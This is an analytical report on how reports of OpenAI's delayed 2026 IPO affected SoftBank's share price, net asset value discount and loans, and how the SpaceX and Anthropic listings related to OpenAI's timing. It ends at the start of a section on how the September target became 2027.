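According to AllMind's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Yoshimitsu Goto confirmed in August that SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, worth about $111 billion at the spring valuation, would reach 13% with its October payment. SoftBank also owns about 90% of Arm, whose designs many companies use in their chips, and has stakes in hundreds of startups.

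Investors compare SoftBank's share price with its net asset value, which SoftBank Group (2026) defines as the value of its holdings minus its adjusted net debt. On 30 September the holdings were worth ¥71.14 trillion and the adjusted net debt was ¥11.30 trillion, according to SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026). That left a net asset value of ¥59.84 trillion, or ¥10,499 a share. The shares traded at ¥6,430, a 39% discount to that value.

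Holding companies often trade at a discount to the value of their assets because shareholders cannot sell those assets themselves, and may distrust the managers' next investment or the values the company puts on its private holdings. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at the Japanese bank Resona Holdings, argued that a public price for OpenAI would make SoftBank's whole portfolio easier to value, which could narrow its discount, according to 杨 in *OpenAI推迟IPO重创软银*.

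On 23 June SoftBank had net assets of ¥74 trillion and a market value of ¥37 trillion, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026), so its shares traded at a 50% discount to net assets. If the discount had narrowed to 40%, SoftBank's market value would have risen by 20%, to ¥44.4 trillion, even without any increase in OpenAI's value.

There are good reasons to doubt that a listing would have narrowed SoftBank's discount to the value of its holdings. Arm is already publicly traded, and SoftBank's Arm shares were worth ¥55 trillion that day, far more than SoftBank's entire market value. A lack of public prices therefore cannot be the main reason for the discount. An OpenAI listing would also let investors buy OpenAI directly, so some would no longer need SoftBank shares to invest in it.

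The discount has not followed the prospects of an IPO either. It was 39.8% in August 2025, down from 57% a year earlier, according to Alpha Spread's *SoftBank Group Corp* (2025). A UBS analyst quoted in *SoftBank undervalued as AI bets could narrow deep NAV discount* argued in 2025 that investors eager for AI shares would not keep applying such a discount to a company with about 80% of its assets in AI. By June 2026, after OpenAI had submitted its draft to the SEC, the discount had widened to 50%. It was back to 39% at the end of September, after Altman had ruled out a listing that year. The comparison is rough because Arm's share price moved so much in those months, but it gives Takei's argument little support.

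### 21 May: up almost 20%

The reports of 20 May appeared during the American day, when the Tokyo market was closed. On 21 May, SoftBank shares closed 19.85% higher. The Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies, rose 3.14%, and the broader Topix index rose 1.64%, according to *Japanese Stocks Surge as SoftBank Jumps 20%* (Samonte, 2026).

Investors had other good news that day. Nvidia had reported strong results, Samsung had averted a strike, and President Trump said talks with Iran were in their final stages. In May, SB Energy, SoftBank's American power and data center company, also submitted a confidential draft S-1 for its own IPO. Samonte attributed SoftBank's jump to the OpenAI reports, but earlier in the day, when the shares were up about 16%, an item on the same site credited Nvidia's results.

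SoftBank had also risen 18% on 7 May, two weeks before the reports, according to Oninvest's *OpenAI partner stocks had their strongest jump in 6 years*. Japanese investors were catching up with a worldwide rise in AI shares after a long holiday. SoftBank could evidently gain almost as much in a day as it did after the reports, without news of an imminent OpenAI filing.

### 4 June: down about 10%

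SoftBank's shares reached a record on 25 May and kept rising. By early June they had more than doubled in two months, and SoftBank had overtaken Toyota in market value. A plan for a $52 billion data center project in France pushed the shares up further at the start of June.

SoftBank's shares then fell as much as 11% on 4 June and were down 10.4% at ¥7,449 in the early afternoon, according to 新浪财经's *OpenAI竞争对手推进IPO计划 软银股价在近期大涨后回落* (2026). OpenAI's rival SpaceX had announced the day before that it would sell about $75 billion of shares, and Anthropic, another rival, had announced its confidential IPO filing that Monday. Investors may have worried that both companies would find it easier to pay for computing. Some of the selling was probably profit-taking after the shares' steep rise.

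### 26 June: down 12.5%

On 26 June, the first Tokyo trading day after the New York Times reported a likely delay to 2027, SoftBank closed down 12.53%, according to The Business Times' *Nikkei ends 4% lower as SoftBank tanks on OpenAI IPO delay report* (2026). The shares had fallen more than 14% during the day. 杨 called the drop SoftBank's largest one-day fall since August 2024. IANS's *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026) called it the biggest intraday fall in more than three months. Both can be right, because shares can recover from a sharp intraday fall before the close.

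The Nikkei fell 4.15% and the Topix 1.32%, according to News On Japan's *Nikkei Tumbles As AI Rally Reverses*, which mentioned profit-taking as well as OpenAI. The day before, the Nikkei had risen 4.61% to a record after strong results from the memory chip maker Micron, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Nikkei ends at record high on AI, tech gains* (2026). The fall undid most of that gain, leaving the Nikkei up 0.3% over the two days.

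Technology shares were falling elsewhere in Asia too. South Korea's main index dropped more than 8% at one point, and Apple's price increases had raised fears that expensive hardware would reduce demand, according to 券商中国's *利空突袭，万亿巨头，突然跳水！啥情况？* (2026). The same article reported that OpenAI, at the US government's request, would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to customers the government had approved. Investors could also have sold SoftBank because of that news.

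### 14 September: down as much as 13%

Fortune published Altman's "not 2026" comment on Saturday 12 September. That weekend, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models. AI shares fell around the world on Monday, and SoftBank dropped as much as 13% during the day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*. Chip companies fell hardest.

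The call for a slowdown was probably the main cause, because it affected every company that sells AI equipment. The IPO date mattered mostly to OpenAI's own shareholders, who had known since June that a delay was likely.

| Date | Listing news | SoftBank's largest move during the day | SoftBank at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | OpenAI preparing to file | – | +19.85% |
| 4 June | SpaceX and Anthropic moving ahead | −11% | – |
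| 26 June | OpenAI leaning towards 2027 | More than −14% | −12.53% |
| 14 September | Altman rules out 2026 | −13% | – |

The dashes matter because an intraday figure can record the day's high or low, and comparing it with another day's closing figure exaggerates the difference. Headlines gave 13% for both 26 June and 14 September, which made the two falls look equal, but SoftBank closed down about 13% on 26 June, while 13% was its intraday low on 14 September.

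By 30 September, SoftBank's shares had nearly recovered from the falls. They cost ¥6,430, close to the roughly ¥6,500 implied by Quartr's figures for 23 June, before the news of the delay.

### Subtracting the market's move

Economists use an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share. They look at earlier months to see how the share usually moves with a market index. If it tends to rise 2% when the index rises 1%, its beta is 2. They multiply the index's move on the day of the news by the beta and subtract the result from the share's own move. The remainder is the abnormal return, the part of the share's move that the market does not explain.

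The simplest calculation assumes a beta of 1 and subtracts the index's return from SoftBank's. SoftBank's beta is probably higher, because the stock is volatile and the company has large AI holdings. The last row below uses a beta of 2 as an illustration.

| | 21 May | 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's closing move | +19.85% | −12.53% |
| After subtracting the Topix | +18.2 points | −11.2 points |
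| After subtracting the Nikkei | +16.7 points | −8.4 points |
| After subtracting twice the Nikkei | +13.6 points | −4.2 points |

The May result is fairly solid, because SoftBank beat the market by at least 13 percentage points in every version of the calculation. The June result depends much more on the method. With a beta of 2 and the Nikkei as the market, the market's move accounts for two-thirds of SoftBank's fall.

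Neither index is an ideal benchmark. The Nikkei includes SoftBank, so subtracting the Nikkei's return from SoftBank's removes some of the effect being measured. If SoftBank made up 8% of the index, its jump would account for about 1.6 percentage points of the Nikkei's 3.14% rise on 21 May. The Topix is too broad, since it contains many banks, carmakers and retailers that have little to do with AI.

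On 21 May, five other AI-related shares that Samonte listed, including the chip equipment makers Advantest and Tokyo Electron, rose 7.5% on average, about 12 percentage points less than SoftBank. This comparison probably understates SoftBank's lead over AI-related shares in general, because Samonte picked those five for their strong gains.

An event study also cannot separate the effects of news that arrives between the same two closing prices. Nvidia's results and the OpenAI reports both reached Tokyo that morning, so SoftBank's abnormal return includes the reaction to both, and to any news about SB Energy.

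Economists also check whether the abnormal return is unusual for the company. SoftBank moved by 10% or more at some point on at least six trading days between May and November. One was 20 November, when it fell as much as 16.58% in a wider drop in technology shares, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). The Nikkei fell 5.06% in the same sell-off, according to International Business Times' *Nikkei 225 Plunges 5% in Fifth-Biggest Point Drop Ever* (2026). Because SoftBank is so volatile, an abnormal fall of 4 to 11 points is weaker evidence that news moved its shares than it would be for a steadier company.

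### What the moves imply about OpenAI's value

The jump in SoftBank's shares on 21 May added about $35 billion to the company's market value. If the whole gain came from its 13% stake in OpenAI, investors must have raised their valuation of OpenAI by about $270 billion overnight, from $852 billion to about $1.12 trillion.

SoftBank probably owned between 10% and 11% of OpenAI in May, given that Parameter put the value of its stake at $79.6 billion at the end of March. It did not yet own 13% because it had paid only one of that year's three $10 billion installments. But 13% is still the better figure for this check, because SoftBank had agreed to buy the remaining shares at a fixed price and would gain on those too if OpenAI became more valuable.

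Subtracting the Nikkei's rise leaves a gain of about $29 billion, which still implies that OpenAI was worth about $227 billion more. The reports on 20 May contained little to justify this. They described a filing date and a target of more than $1 trillion, which Reuters had reported the previous October. Even if investors had become certain that OpenAI was worth $1 trillion, SoftBank's share of the increase would have been only $19 billion.

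Investors' hopes that the discount to net asset value would narrow could explain some of the rest. At the net asset values of March and June, the discount would have had to narrow by 8 to 14 percentage points to add $35 billion. Investors may well have hoped for that, even if they had little reason to.

The same check can be applied to 26 June, when SoftBank lost about ¥5.1 trillion of market value by the close, or $32 billion at early June's exchange rate. Dividing that by SoftBank's 13% stake implies that OpenAI had lost about $245 billion of value. A delay alone cannot explain a loss that large. For an investor who wants a 10% annual return, waiting six more months for the stake's $111 billion costs about $5 billion. The New York Times also reported worse news than a delay, which was that OpenAI's advisers thought a 2026 listing would value the company below $1 trillion. But a valuation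 just under that target would still have been above the $852 billion of the spring round.

### Arm and other companies

Arm probably explains more of SoftBank's rise that spring than OpenAI does. SoftBank's net asset value grew from ¥40.1 trillion at the end of March to ¥72.3 trillion at the end of June. Yet the company recorded no valuation gain on OpenAI in those three months, according to The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026). Most of the increase must have come from other holdings, of which Arm was by far the largest.

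At June's prices, a 10% rise in Arm's share price would have added ¥5.5 trillion, or about $34 billion, to SoftBank's net assets. That is almost exactly SoftBank's gain on 21 May. Strong results from Nvidia are good news for Arm, because Nvidia uses Arm's designs in its Grace processors and both companies benefit when customers build data centers.

Microsoft owns more of OpenAI than SoftBank does, but its shares were a poor way to bet on the IPO. If Microsoft owns 23% of OpenAI, as estimated earlier, a $270 billion rise in OpenAI's value would be worth about $62 billion to it. That is about 2% of Microsoft's $3 trillion value, a gain that can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's price change.

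Oracle and CoreWeave could also benefit from a listing. They rent computing power to OpenAI, and an IPO would make OpenAI more likely to be able to pay them. Their shares also respond to interest rates, construction costs and other customers' orders, so a reaction to the OpenAI reports would be hard to isolate. The banks had little at stake. A 1% fee on a $60 billion IPO would be $600 million, split among several banks.

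### SoftBank's loans and why lenders cared

SoftBank borrowed heavily to pay for its OpenAI shares. In March 2026 it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term financing. The loan was due in March 2027, according to SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*.

A September listing would have fitted the loan's due date well, because the usual lock-up would have ended in mid-March 2027. A listing in 2027 would push the first sale well past that date. But SoftBank preferred to keep its holdings and borrow against them, and did not plan to rely on selling. It named OpenAI as a holding that could support more borrowing in the future.

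A public price for OpenAI matters a good deal for that kind of loan. In a margin loan, the borrower pledges shares to the lender. If the share price falls too far, the lender can demand more collateral or early repayment, and can sell the shares if the borrower cannot meet the demand. When the shares do not trade, the lender has no daily price to watch and may need months to find a buyer, so it will usually lend less against them or charge more interest. A delayed IPO leaves lenders in that position for longer.

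SoftBank still found lenders. By mid-September it had a $10 billion margin loan backed by its OpenAI stake, and Bloomberg reported that it had also obtained a two-year loan of $11.87 billion, according to Stanciuc. SoftBank had asked for $10 billion in the two-year loan, and about 20 banks took part. It had announced that on 15 September, six months early, it would repay the $25.9 billion still outstanding on the bridge loan. The two-year loan runs until about September 2028, so SoftBank now has much less need for OpenAI to list by a particular date.

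The banks signed before Altman said publicly that OpenAI would not list in 2026, but more than two months after the New York Times reported that a delay was likely. This suggests they were not counting on a listing that year. SoftBank was already seeking more money and was meeting investors in New York about selling $10 billion to $20 billion of junk bonds, which pay higher interest because the borrower is more likely to default.

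SoftBank tells lenders to judge it by its loan-to-value ratio, its net debt divided by the value of its holdings. It aims to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and 35% in an emergency. It was 17.0% in March, 13% in June and 15.9% in September. Goto said June's level was perhaps "too safe" and that SoftBank might need to invest more.

The September figures allow a rough test of that confidence. If the OpenAI stake became worthless, the ratio would rise to about 21%, still within the normal limit. If Arm's shares halved instead, it would be about 23%. If both happened, it would reach about 35%, the emergency limit. Both could happen at once, because a collapse in demand for AI would hurt both companies. SoftBank would then have to raise cash while its listed shares were falling and, without an IPO, its OpenAI shares were still very hard to sell.

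## How the listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI affected one another

SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May, Anthropic announced a confidential draft on 1 June, and OpenAI announced its own on 8 June. All three hoped to sell tens of billions of dollars of shares to much the same investors. SpaceX listed in June and Anthropic in November, and their results offer some evidence of whether OpenAI was right to worry about its place in the order of listings.

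### How one large IPO affects the next

The simplest effect is that buying shares in one company leaves investors with less cash for the others. Suppose a $10 billion fund limits its investment in newly listed AI companies to 5% of its money, or $500 million. If it buys $200 million of SpaceX shares and $250 million of Anthropic's, it has $50 million left for OpenAI. Its manager could sell other shares to buy more, but only if she preferred OpenAI to them.

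Companies that were already listed also sought money from the same investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion in early June, and Meta was considering a share sale too, according to The Week.

A fund that made money on the first IPO is also likely to be receptive to the second, while one that lost money will probably want a lower price. Andrew Ross Sorkin wrote on 9 June that OpenAI's decision to go public depended on the outcome of SpaceX's IPO more than on almost anything else.

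The first company to list also gives investors a price and accounts to compare with the next company's. Anthropic is a much better comparison for OpenAI than SpaceX is, because both sell access to AI models, while SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service.

The banks also linked the listings, since Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were preparing OpenAI's IPO and probably worked on SpaceX's too. A bank that runs an IPO learns how much each large fund ordered and at what price, which helps it advise the next company. It also has a reason to space out the IPOs, because its staff would be calling the same clients for each one. There is no evidence that the banks delayed OpenAI's IPO for this reason.

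### Index rules that make funds buy early

An index fund holds the shares in a published list, such as the Nasdaq-100 or the S&P 500, in set proportions. When a company joins the list, the fund has to buy its shares at whatever price they trade, and it usually sells a little of everything else to pay for them. A very large, newly listed company can therefore count on some funds to buy its shares without judging what they are worth.

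The Nasdaq-100 contains 100 of the largest nonfinancial companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. Nasdaq (2026) announced new rules for the index on 30 March, and they took effect on 1 May, six weeks before SpaceX listed. A newly listed company large enough to rank in the top 40 can now join after 15 trading days, according to a July guide (Nasdaq, 2026). Smaller companies still have to wait at least three months.

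Nasdaq also dropped its requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares be available to the public (its free float). SpaceX, which sold about 4% of its shares, and Anthropic, which sold about 5%, would both have had trouble with the old rule. Nasdaq now instead limits a company's weight in the index to three times the value of its free float.

In Nasdaq's example, which is very close to what OpenAI had considered, a company worth $1 trillion sells $60 billion of shares. Nasdaq counts the company as worth $180 billion in the index, which in March meant a weight of about 1%. If funds tracking the index hold $600 billion, they have to buy about $6 billion of the shares, or a tenth of those the company sold.

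Nasdaq followed its timetable for SpaceX. On 26 June, SpaceX's tenth trading day, Nasdaq confirmed that the company would join the Nasdaq 100, according to Birmingham Star's *SpaceX added to Nasdaq 100, set for passive fund boost*. SpaceX joined on 7 July, after its fifteenth trading day. Nasdaq announced Anthropic's entry on the evening of 3 December, the company's tenth trading day. Anthropic could have joined on 11 December, but Nasdaq combined its entry with the index's annual review on 21 December.

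Funds are expected to buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic shares, with the Invesco QQQ fund buying $4.5 billion of that, according to market estimates in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). The purchases would help Anthropic but are small next to the $81.3 billion it raised.

Critics objected that the new rules force ordinary savers to buy too soon. Some respondents to Nasdaq's consultation warned that index money might go to "unproven or overvalued securities" (Nasdaq, 2026). A form letter to the SEC, *Letter Type C* (2026), made the same complaint about very large companies with few shares on the market. Nasdaq replied that companies this large are well known and heavily traded, so investors settle on a price quickly.

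SpaceX's share price gives the critics some support. The shares closed at about $160 on the day before SpaceX joined the index, which is when most index funds would have bought. By late October, after the old three-month wait would have ended, they cost about $145, so funds that bought then would have paid roughly 10% less. But the early rule did not make funds buy at the peak in June. One company is not enough to judge the rule by, and funds that had to wait for Anthropic might have paid more.

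On 4 June, after consulting investors, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) decided not to relax its rules for adding the largest companies to the S&P 500, which has far more money tracking it. A company must still have traded for 12 months, have a free float of at least 10%, and have made a net profit both in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. S&P did make it easier for huge companies with a small float to enter its total market indexes, which cover nearly every US share but matter less to fund managers.

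SpaceX therefore cannot join the S&P 500 before June 2027, and analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI did not expect it to make an annual profit until that year, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026). OpenAI would probably wait longer, because Rolfes does not expect it to break even until about 2030. If OpenAI lists on Nasdaq, it could join the Nasdaq-100 within a month but stay outside the S&P 500 for years.

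### SpaceX in June

SpaceX began competing directly for AI investors' money in February, when it merged with Musk's xAI in a deal valuing the combined company at about $1.25 trillion. In 2025, SpaceX lost $4.9 billion on revenue that rose 33% to $18.7 billion, according to ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026).

The IPO price valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion, or 95 times its 2025 revenue. Trading began on Friday 12 June, 23 days after the company published its S-1, and the first trade was at $150. The shares rose about 50% in three days and reached about $202. By 25 June, the day the New York Times reported OpenAI's likely delay, they had fallen to about $153, a quarter below the peak.

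CBS News reported that SpaceX raised $75 billion, while other reports said it raised more than $85 billion. The difference is probably due to an over-allotment option, which lets underwriters buy extra shares from the company at the offering price, usually up to 15% more. An extra 15% would bring the $75 billion to $86.25 billion.

Under the option, the underwriters sell their clients 15% more shares than the company has issued, so they owe those clients shares they do not yet have. If the market price rises, they buy the missing shares from the company at the offering price, and the company raises more money. If the price falls, they buy the shares for less on the exchange, which helps support the price. SpaceX's shares rose at first, so its underwriters had a strong reason to use the option.

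SpaceX's shares have since lost most of their early gains. They were at $127.44 on 27 November, down 12% in 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). The prices in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) imply a close of about $132 on 4 December.

Investors who paid $202 in June are down 35%, those who bought at the first trade are down 12%, and those who bought in the IPO itself have roughly broken even. A 50% rise to about $202 implies an offering price of around $135, which would make SpaceX worth about $1.73 trillion at the December price.

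### Anthropic's accounts

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion that spring, more than OpenAI for the first time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, 147 days after submitting its confidential draft, and added results for July to September a week later.

| | Anthropic, April–June | Anthropic, July–September | OpenAI, July–September |
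|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Operating result | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion | About −$13.5 billion |

In 2025 OpenAI had almost three times Anthropic's revenue, $13.1 billion against $4.6 billion. But in the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic took in about $33.3 billion and OpenAI $22.4 billion. This comparison would have embarrassed OpenAI if it had published its own prospectus. Anthropic's figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

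Some of that lead comes from accounting, because Anthropic reports gross revenue and OpenAI reports net. With Rolfes's 30% adjustment, Anthropic's nine-month revenue would be about $23.3 billion, only slightly more than OpenAI's. OpenAI also grew as fast as Anthropic in the latest quarter. Such an adjustment would not change the difference in losses, because the cloud providers' share appears in both Anthropic's revenue and its costs.

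Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was less worrying than it looks because it included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without them, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The more serious cause was that Anthropic had to buy computing at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. Lower prices and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

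Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion, and the third quarter brought the total for the year to $104 billion. Most of the third-quarter loss was a noncash charge on convertible notes, similar to the one that inflated OpenAI's net loss. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, called much of the $104 billion a "one-off charge", but the charges continued into the third quarter.

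Anthropic also disclosed $895.4 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing. In April Rolfes expected investors to prefer Anthropic, partly because it had committed to far less computing spending relative to its size. Anthropic's commitments are now 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's $665 billion of commitments was 28 times its annualized revenue in March, but 17 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI has probably signed more contracts since, so Anthropic likely still has an advantage, but a smaller one than Rolfes described.

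Part of Anthropic's prospectus helps OpenAI answer critics who have attacked it for signing enormous contracts years in advance. Anthropic's experience shows that buying too little in advance is also expensive, and OpenAI's bankers can cite the audited filing when they explain the contracts to investors.

### Anthropic's sale and its shares since

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. According to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026), up to 20% of the shares were for individual investors, a much larger proportion than they usually get.

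Some of the money from Anthropic's IPO may have gone to existing shareholders, because the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for them to sell shares alongside the company.

News reports called Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO the largest ever. It was larger than the $75 billion SpaceX raised before its over-allotment option, but smaller than the $86 billion total with the option included. The $81.3 billion figure dates from the first day of trading, so it probably excludes Anthropic's own over-allotment option, and the fair comparison is with $75 billion. On the usual terms, Anthropic's underwriters could have added up to about $12 billion. But the shares soon fell below $83, so the underwriters could buy at least some of the extra shares more cheaply on the exchange.

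Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and reached $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They fell back to near $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The close was 13% below the opening price. Anthropic's gain came on a bad day for technology companies, with the Nasdaq Composite down 2.3%.

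*'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares that day without waiting for a lock-up to end. These early sales may have held the price down a little, but they also left fewer shares that could be sold all at once later.

Within a week Anthropic's shares had fallen below $83. They touched $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Then they rose for six straight trading days and closed on 3 December at $121.04, 46% above the offering price, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The next day they set a record of $124.17 and dropped to $114.44 within the first 20 minutes of trading, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

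Anthropic's market value on 3 December was $1.58 trillion or about $2.2 trillion, depending on which shares are counted. MarketWatch gave the lower figure, which was only 5% above the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, although the share price had risen 46%. MarketWatch and the IPO valuation must use different share counts, about 13 billion and 18 billion respectively. The lower count may leave out Anthropic's nonvoting shares, which its business partners mostly hold, or shares that staff have not yet received. The $2.2 trillion figure uses the IPO count.

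### The three companies side by side

| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private valuation, spring 2026 or earlier | About $1.25 trillion (with xAI) | $965 billion | $852 billion |
| Confidential draft announced | – | 1 June | 8 June |
| Public S-1 | 20 May | 26 October | None |
| First day of trading | 12 June | 19 November | None |
| Valuation at the offering price | About $1.77 trillion | $1.5 trillion | – |
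| Money raised in the IPO | $75 billion, or about $86 billion with extra shares | $81.3 billion | – |
| Latest value | About $1.7 trillion (estimated) | $1.58 trillion to $2.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion sought privately |
| Revenue in 2025 | $18.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue, January–September 2026 | – | $33.3 billion | $22.4 billion |

### What Anthropic's price implies for OpenAI

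Rolfes warned in April that if Anthropic listed first, investors would judge OpenAI's price against Anthropic's. At its offering price, Anthropic was worth 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. The table shows what OpenAI would be worth at this multiple and three others, based on its annualized third-quarter revenue of $40 billion.

| Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's revenue | Multiple | OpenAI at the same multiple |
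|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | As reported | 22 | $0.9 trillion |
| $83 | Cut by 30% | 32 | $1.3 trillion |
| $121.04 | As reported | 32 | $1.3 trillion |
| $121.04 | Cut by 30% | 46 | $1.8 trillion |

In three of the four cases, OpenAI would be worth more than the trillion dollars it wanted. So far the comparison with Anthropic has helped OpenAI more than it has hurt, contrary to what Rolfes feared. But this calculation assumes that a dollar of OpenAI's revenue is worth as much as a dollar of Anthropic's. Investors would surely pay less for a dollar of revenue that comes with an operating loss of $1.35 than for one that comes with a loss of 3 cents.

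Anthropic's sale also gave investors a comparison for OpenAI's unusual structure. Anthropic's founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an outside trust can choose a majority of the board. Public shareholders therefore have little power, but they still paid more than the expected price range. OpenAI's lawyers can use this as a precedent for the Foundation's control. To avoid confusion, they will have to explain that "Class N" shares, which carry no vote at Anthropic, appoint the whole board at OpenAI.

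### Going first or waiting

Before the listings, most commentators thought it was better to go early. The Next Web wrote on 9 June that if demand faltered, the last of the three to file would "pay the highest price for waiting". SpaceX's sale partly fits that view. It went first, when no similar company was on the market to make its price look excessive, and got a far higher multiple of revenue than Anthropic did. But SpaceX would have been hard to compare with other companies whenever it listed, and Musk has many loyal investors, so going first may have had little to do with the higher multiple.

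Anthropic's sale is better evidence for waiting. Anthropic listed second, five months after the first listing and in a falling market, and still sold its shares above the expected range. Its quarterly revenue grew from about $4.7 billion to $17 billion in those months. Raising $81.3 billion at the spring valuation of $965 billion would have meant selling about 8% of the company, but in November it had to sell only 5.4%. Public investors might have paid more than $965 billion in June, so the benefit of waiting is uncertain, but a company growing that fast can gain a lot from a few months' delay.

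The same argument applies to OpenAI, whose revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter. It had also just raised $122 billion, so it had enough cash to wait. A company that is running out of cash, or whose growth is slowing, would be wiser to list early. In June, OpenAI did not know whether it would be better off waiting or listing early, since its second-quarter growth was only 18%.

Waiting put OpenAI at some disadvantage. Until 19 November, investors who wanted to own a leading AI laboratory had to buy private shares that were hard to resell, or a substitute such as SoftBank. Now they can buy Anthropic on any trading day. Altman told the news site Semafor in the week of Anthropic's listing that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply, according to Stan. That was plausible for Anthropic, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's struggle at about the same time to raise $20 billion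 in a private round.

### Was there enough money for all three?

Investors had enough money for both SpaceX and Anthropic, contrary to the simplest form of the fear in May and June. The two companies together raised at least $156 billion, about three and a half times as much as all US IPOs in 2025. Both sold every share they offered, even though Alphabet raised $85 billion in the same year. Fund managers can sell other shares to buy new ones, and the US stock market is worth many times what the companies wanted to raise.

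A more plausible fear is that investors paid for new listings by selling shares in similar companies, which would push those prices down. SpaceX's shares fell 12% in the 30 days to 27 November, a period in which Anthropic published its results, held its road show and listed. Some funds may well have sold SpaceX to buy Anthropic. But technology shares were falling generally, and major US indexes reached seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed because investors were worried about AI. SpaceX then rose 6% when markets reopened after Thanksgiving, while Anthropic was also rising. If investors had simply been moving money from one to the other, one of them should have fallen.

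In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. The shares did prove volatile, trading between $73.85 and $124.17 in their first 12 trading days, but there is little sign so far that the volatility spread to the rest of the market.

The fear remains untested in the form that mattered to OpenAI, three giant offerings in quick succession. Investors had five months between the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings, and OpenAI did not hold one. If OpenAI had listed in September, between the other two, Anthropic might have had to accept less in November. The SpaceX and Anthropic offerings could even have succeeded partly because OpenAI did not list.

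### What the two sales leave open about OpenAI

Neither sale shows what investors would pay for a company with OpenAI's losses. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in all of 2025, while OpenAI lost more than that on its operations every six weeks in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's bankers would have to persuade investors that its losses will shrink as it grows, which neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had to do on the same scale.

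The prices of SpaceX and Anthropic are also less reliable than their size suggests. Only about one share in 20 was sold in each IPO, and most of the rest were under lock-up agreements. On the usual 180-day terms, SpaceX's holders could start to sell around 9 December, and most of Anthropic's could in mid-May 2027. Both companies may have agreed to different dates, as Anthropic did for some of its employees' shares.

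The shares under lock-up are worth much more than those sold in the IPOs. At the price on 3 December, the Anthropic shares that investors did not buy in the IPO were worth about $2 trillion. If their owners sold only 5% of them when the lock-up ended, that would be about $100 billion of shares, more than OpenAI had ever considered selling. Index funds would buy some of them, because Nasdaq raises a company's weight at its quarterly reviews as its float grows. S&P Dow Jones Indices may also spread such increases over time to soften the effect on prices.

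OpenAI now aims to list in 2027. If it did so in May or June, it would be selling shares just as Anthropic's early backers and staff were free to sell theirs, a difficulty it would not have faced in September 2026. Listing earlier in 2027 would avoid most of that competition, but OpenAI would have to finish its audited 2026 accounts and the rest of its SEC review in the first few months of the year.

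## How the September 2026 target became 2027

OpenAI did not have to announce a delay because it had never announced a September listing. The September date came from unnamed sources in May, and PitchBook noted in July that the company had not committed to any date. Over the following months, OpenAI's executives settled on 2027, partly in staff meetings whose contents leaked and partly in public.

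| Date (2026) | Who | What they said about timing | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | OpenAI | No decision yet, "may be a while" | Published notice |
| By 10 June | Altman, to staff | "Within the next year" | News reports |
| 25 June | Three people involved in the discussions | Leaning towards 2027 | New York Times, unnamed sources |
| 19 August | Friar, to staff | In 2027, or sooner | CNBC, two unnamed sources |
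| 11 September | Altman | "Not 2026" | Interview with Fortune |
| 4 November | Brockman | Ready in 2027 | On stage at a conference |
| 3 December | Brockman, to staff | "We're going to become a public company" | Memo seen by Bloomberg and CNBC |
| 8 December | Brockman | 2027 "most likely" | On stage at a conference |

### June: a lower price or a later date

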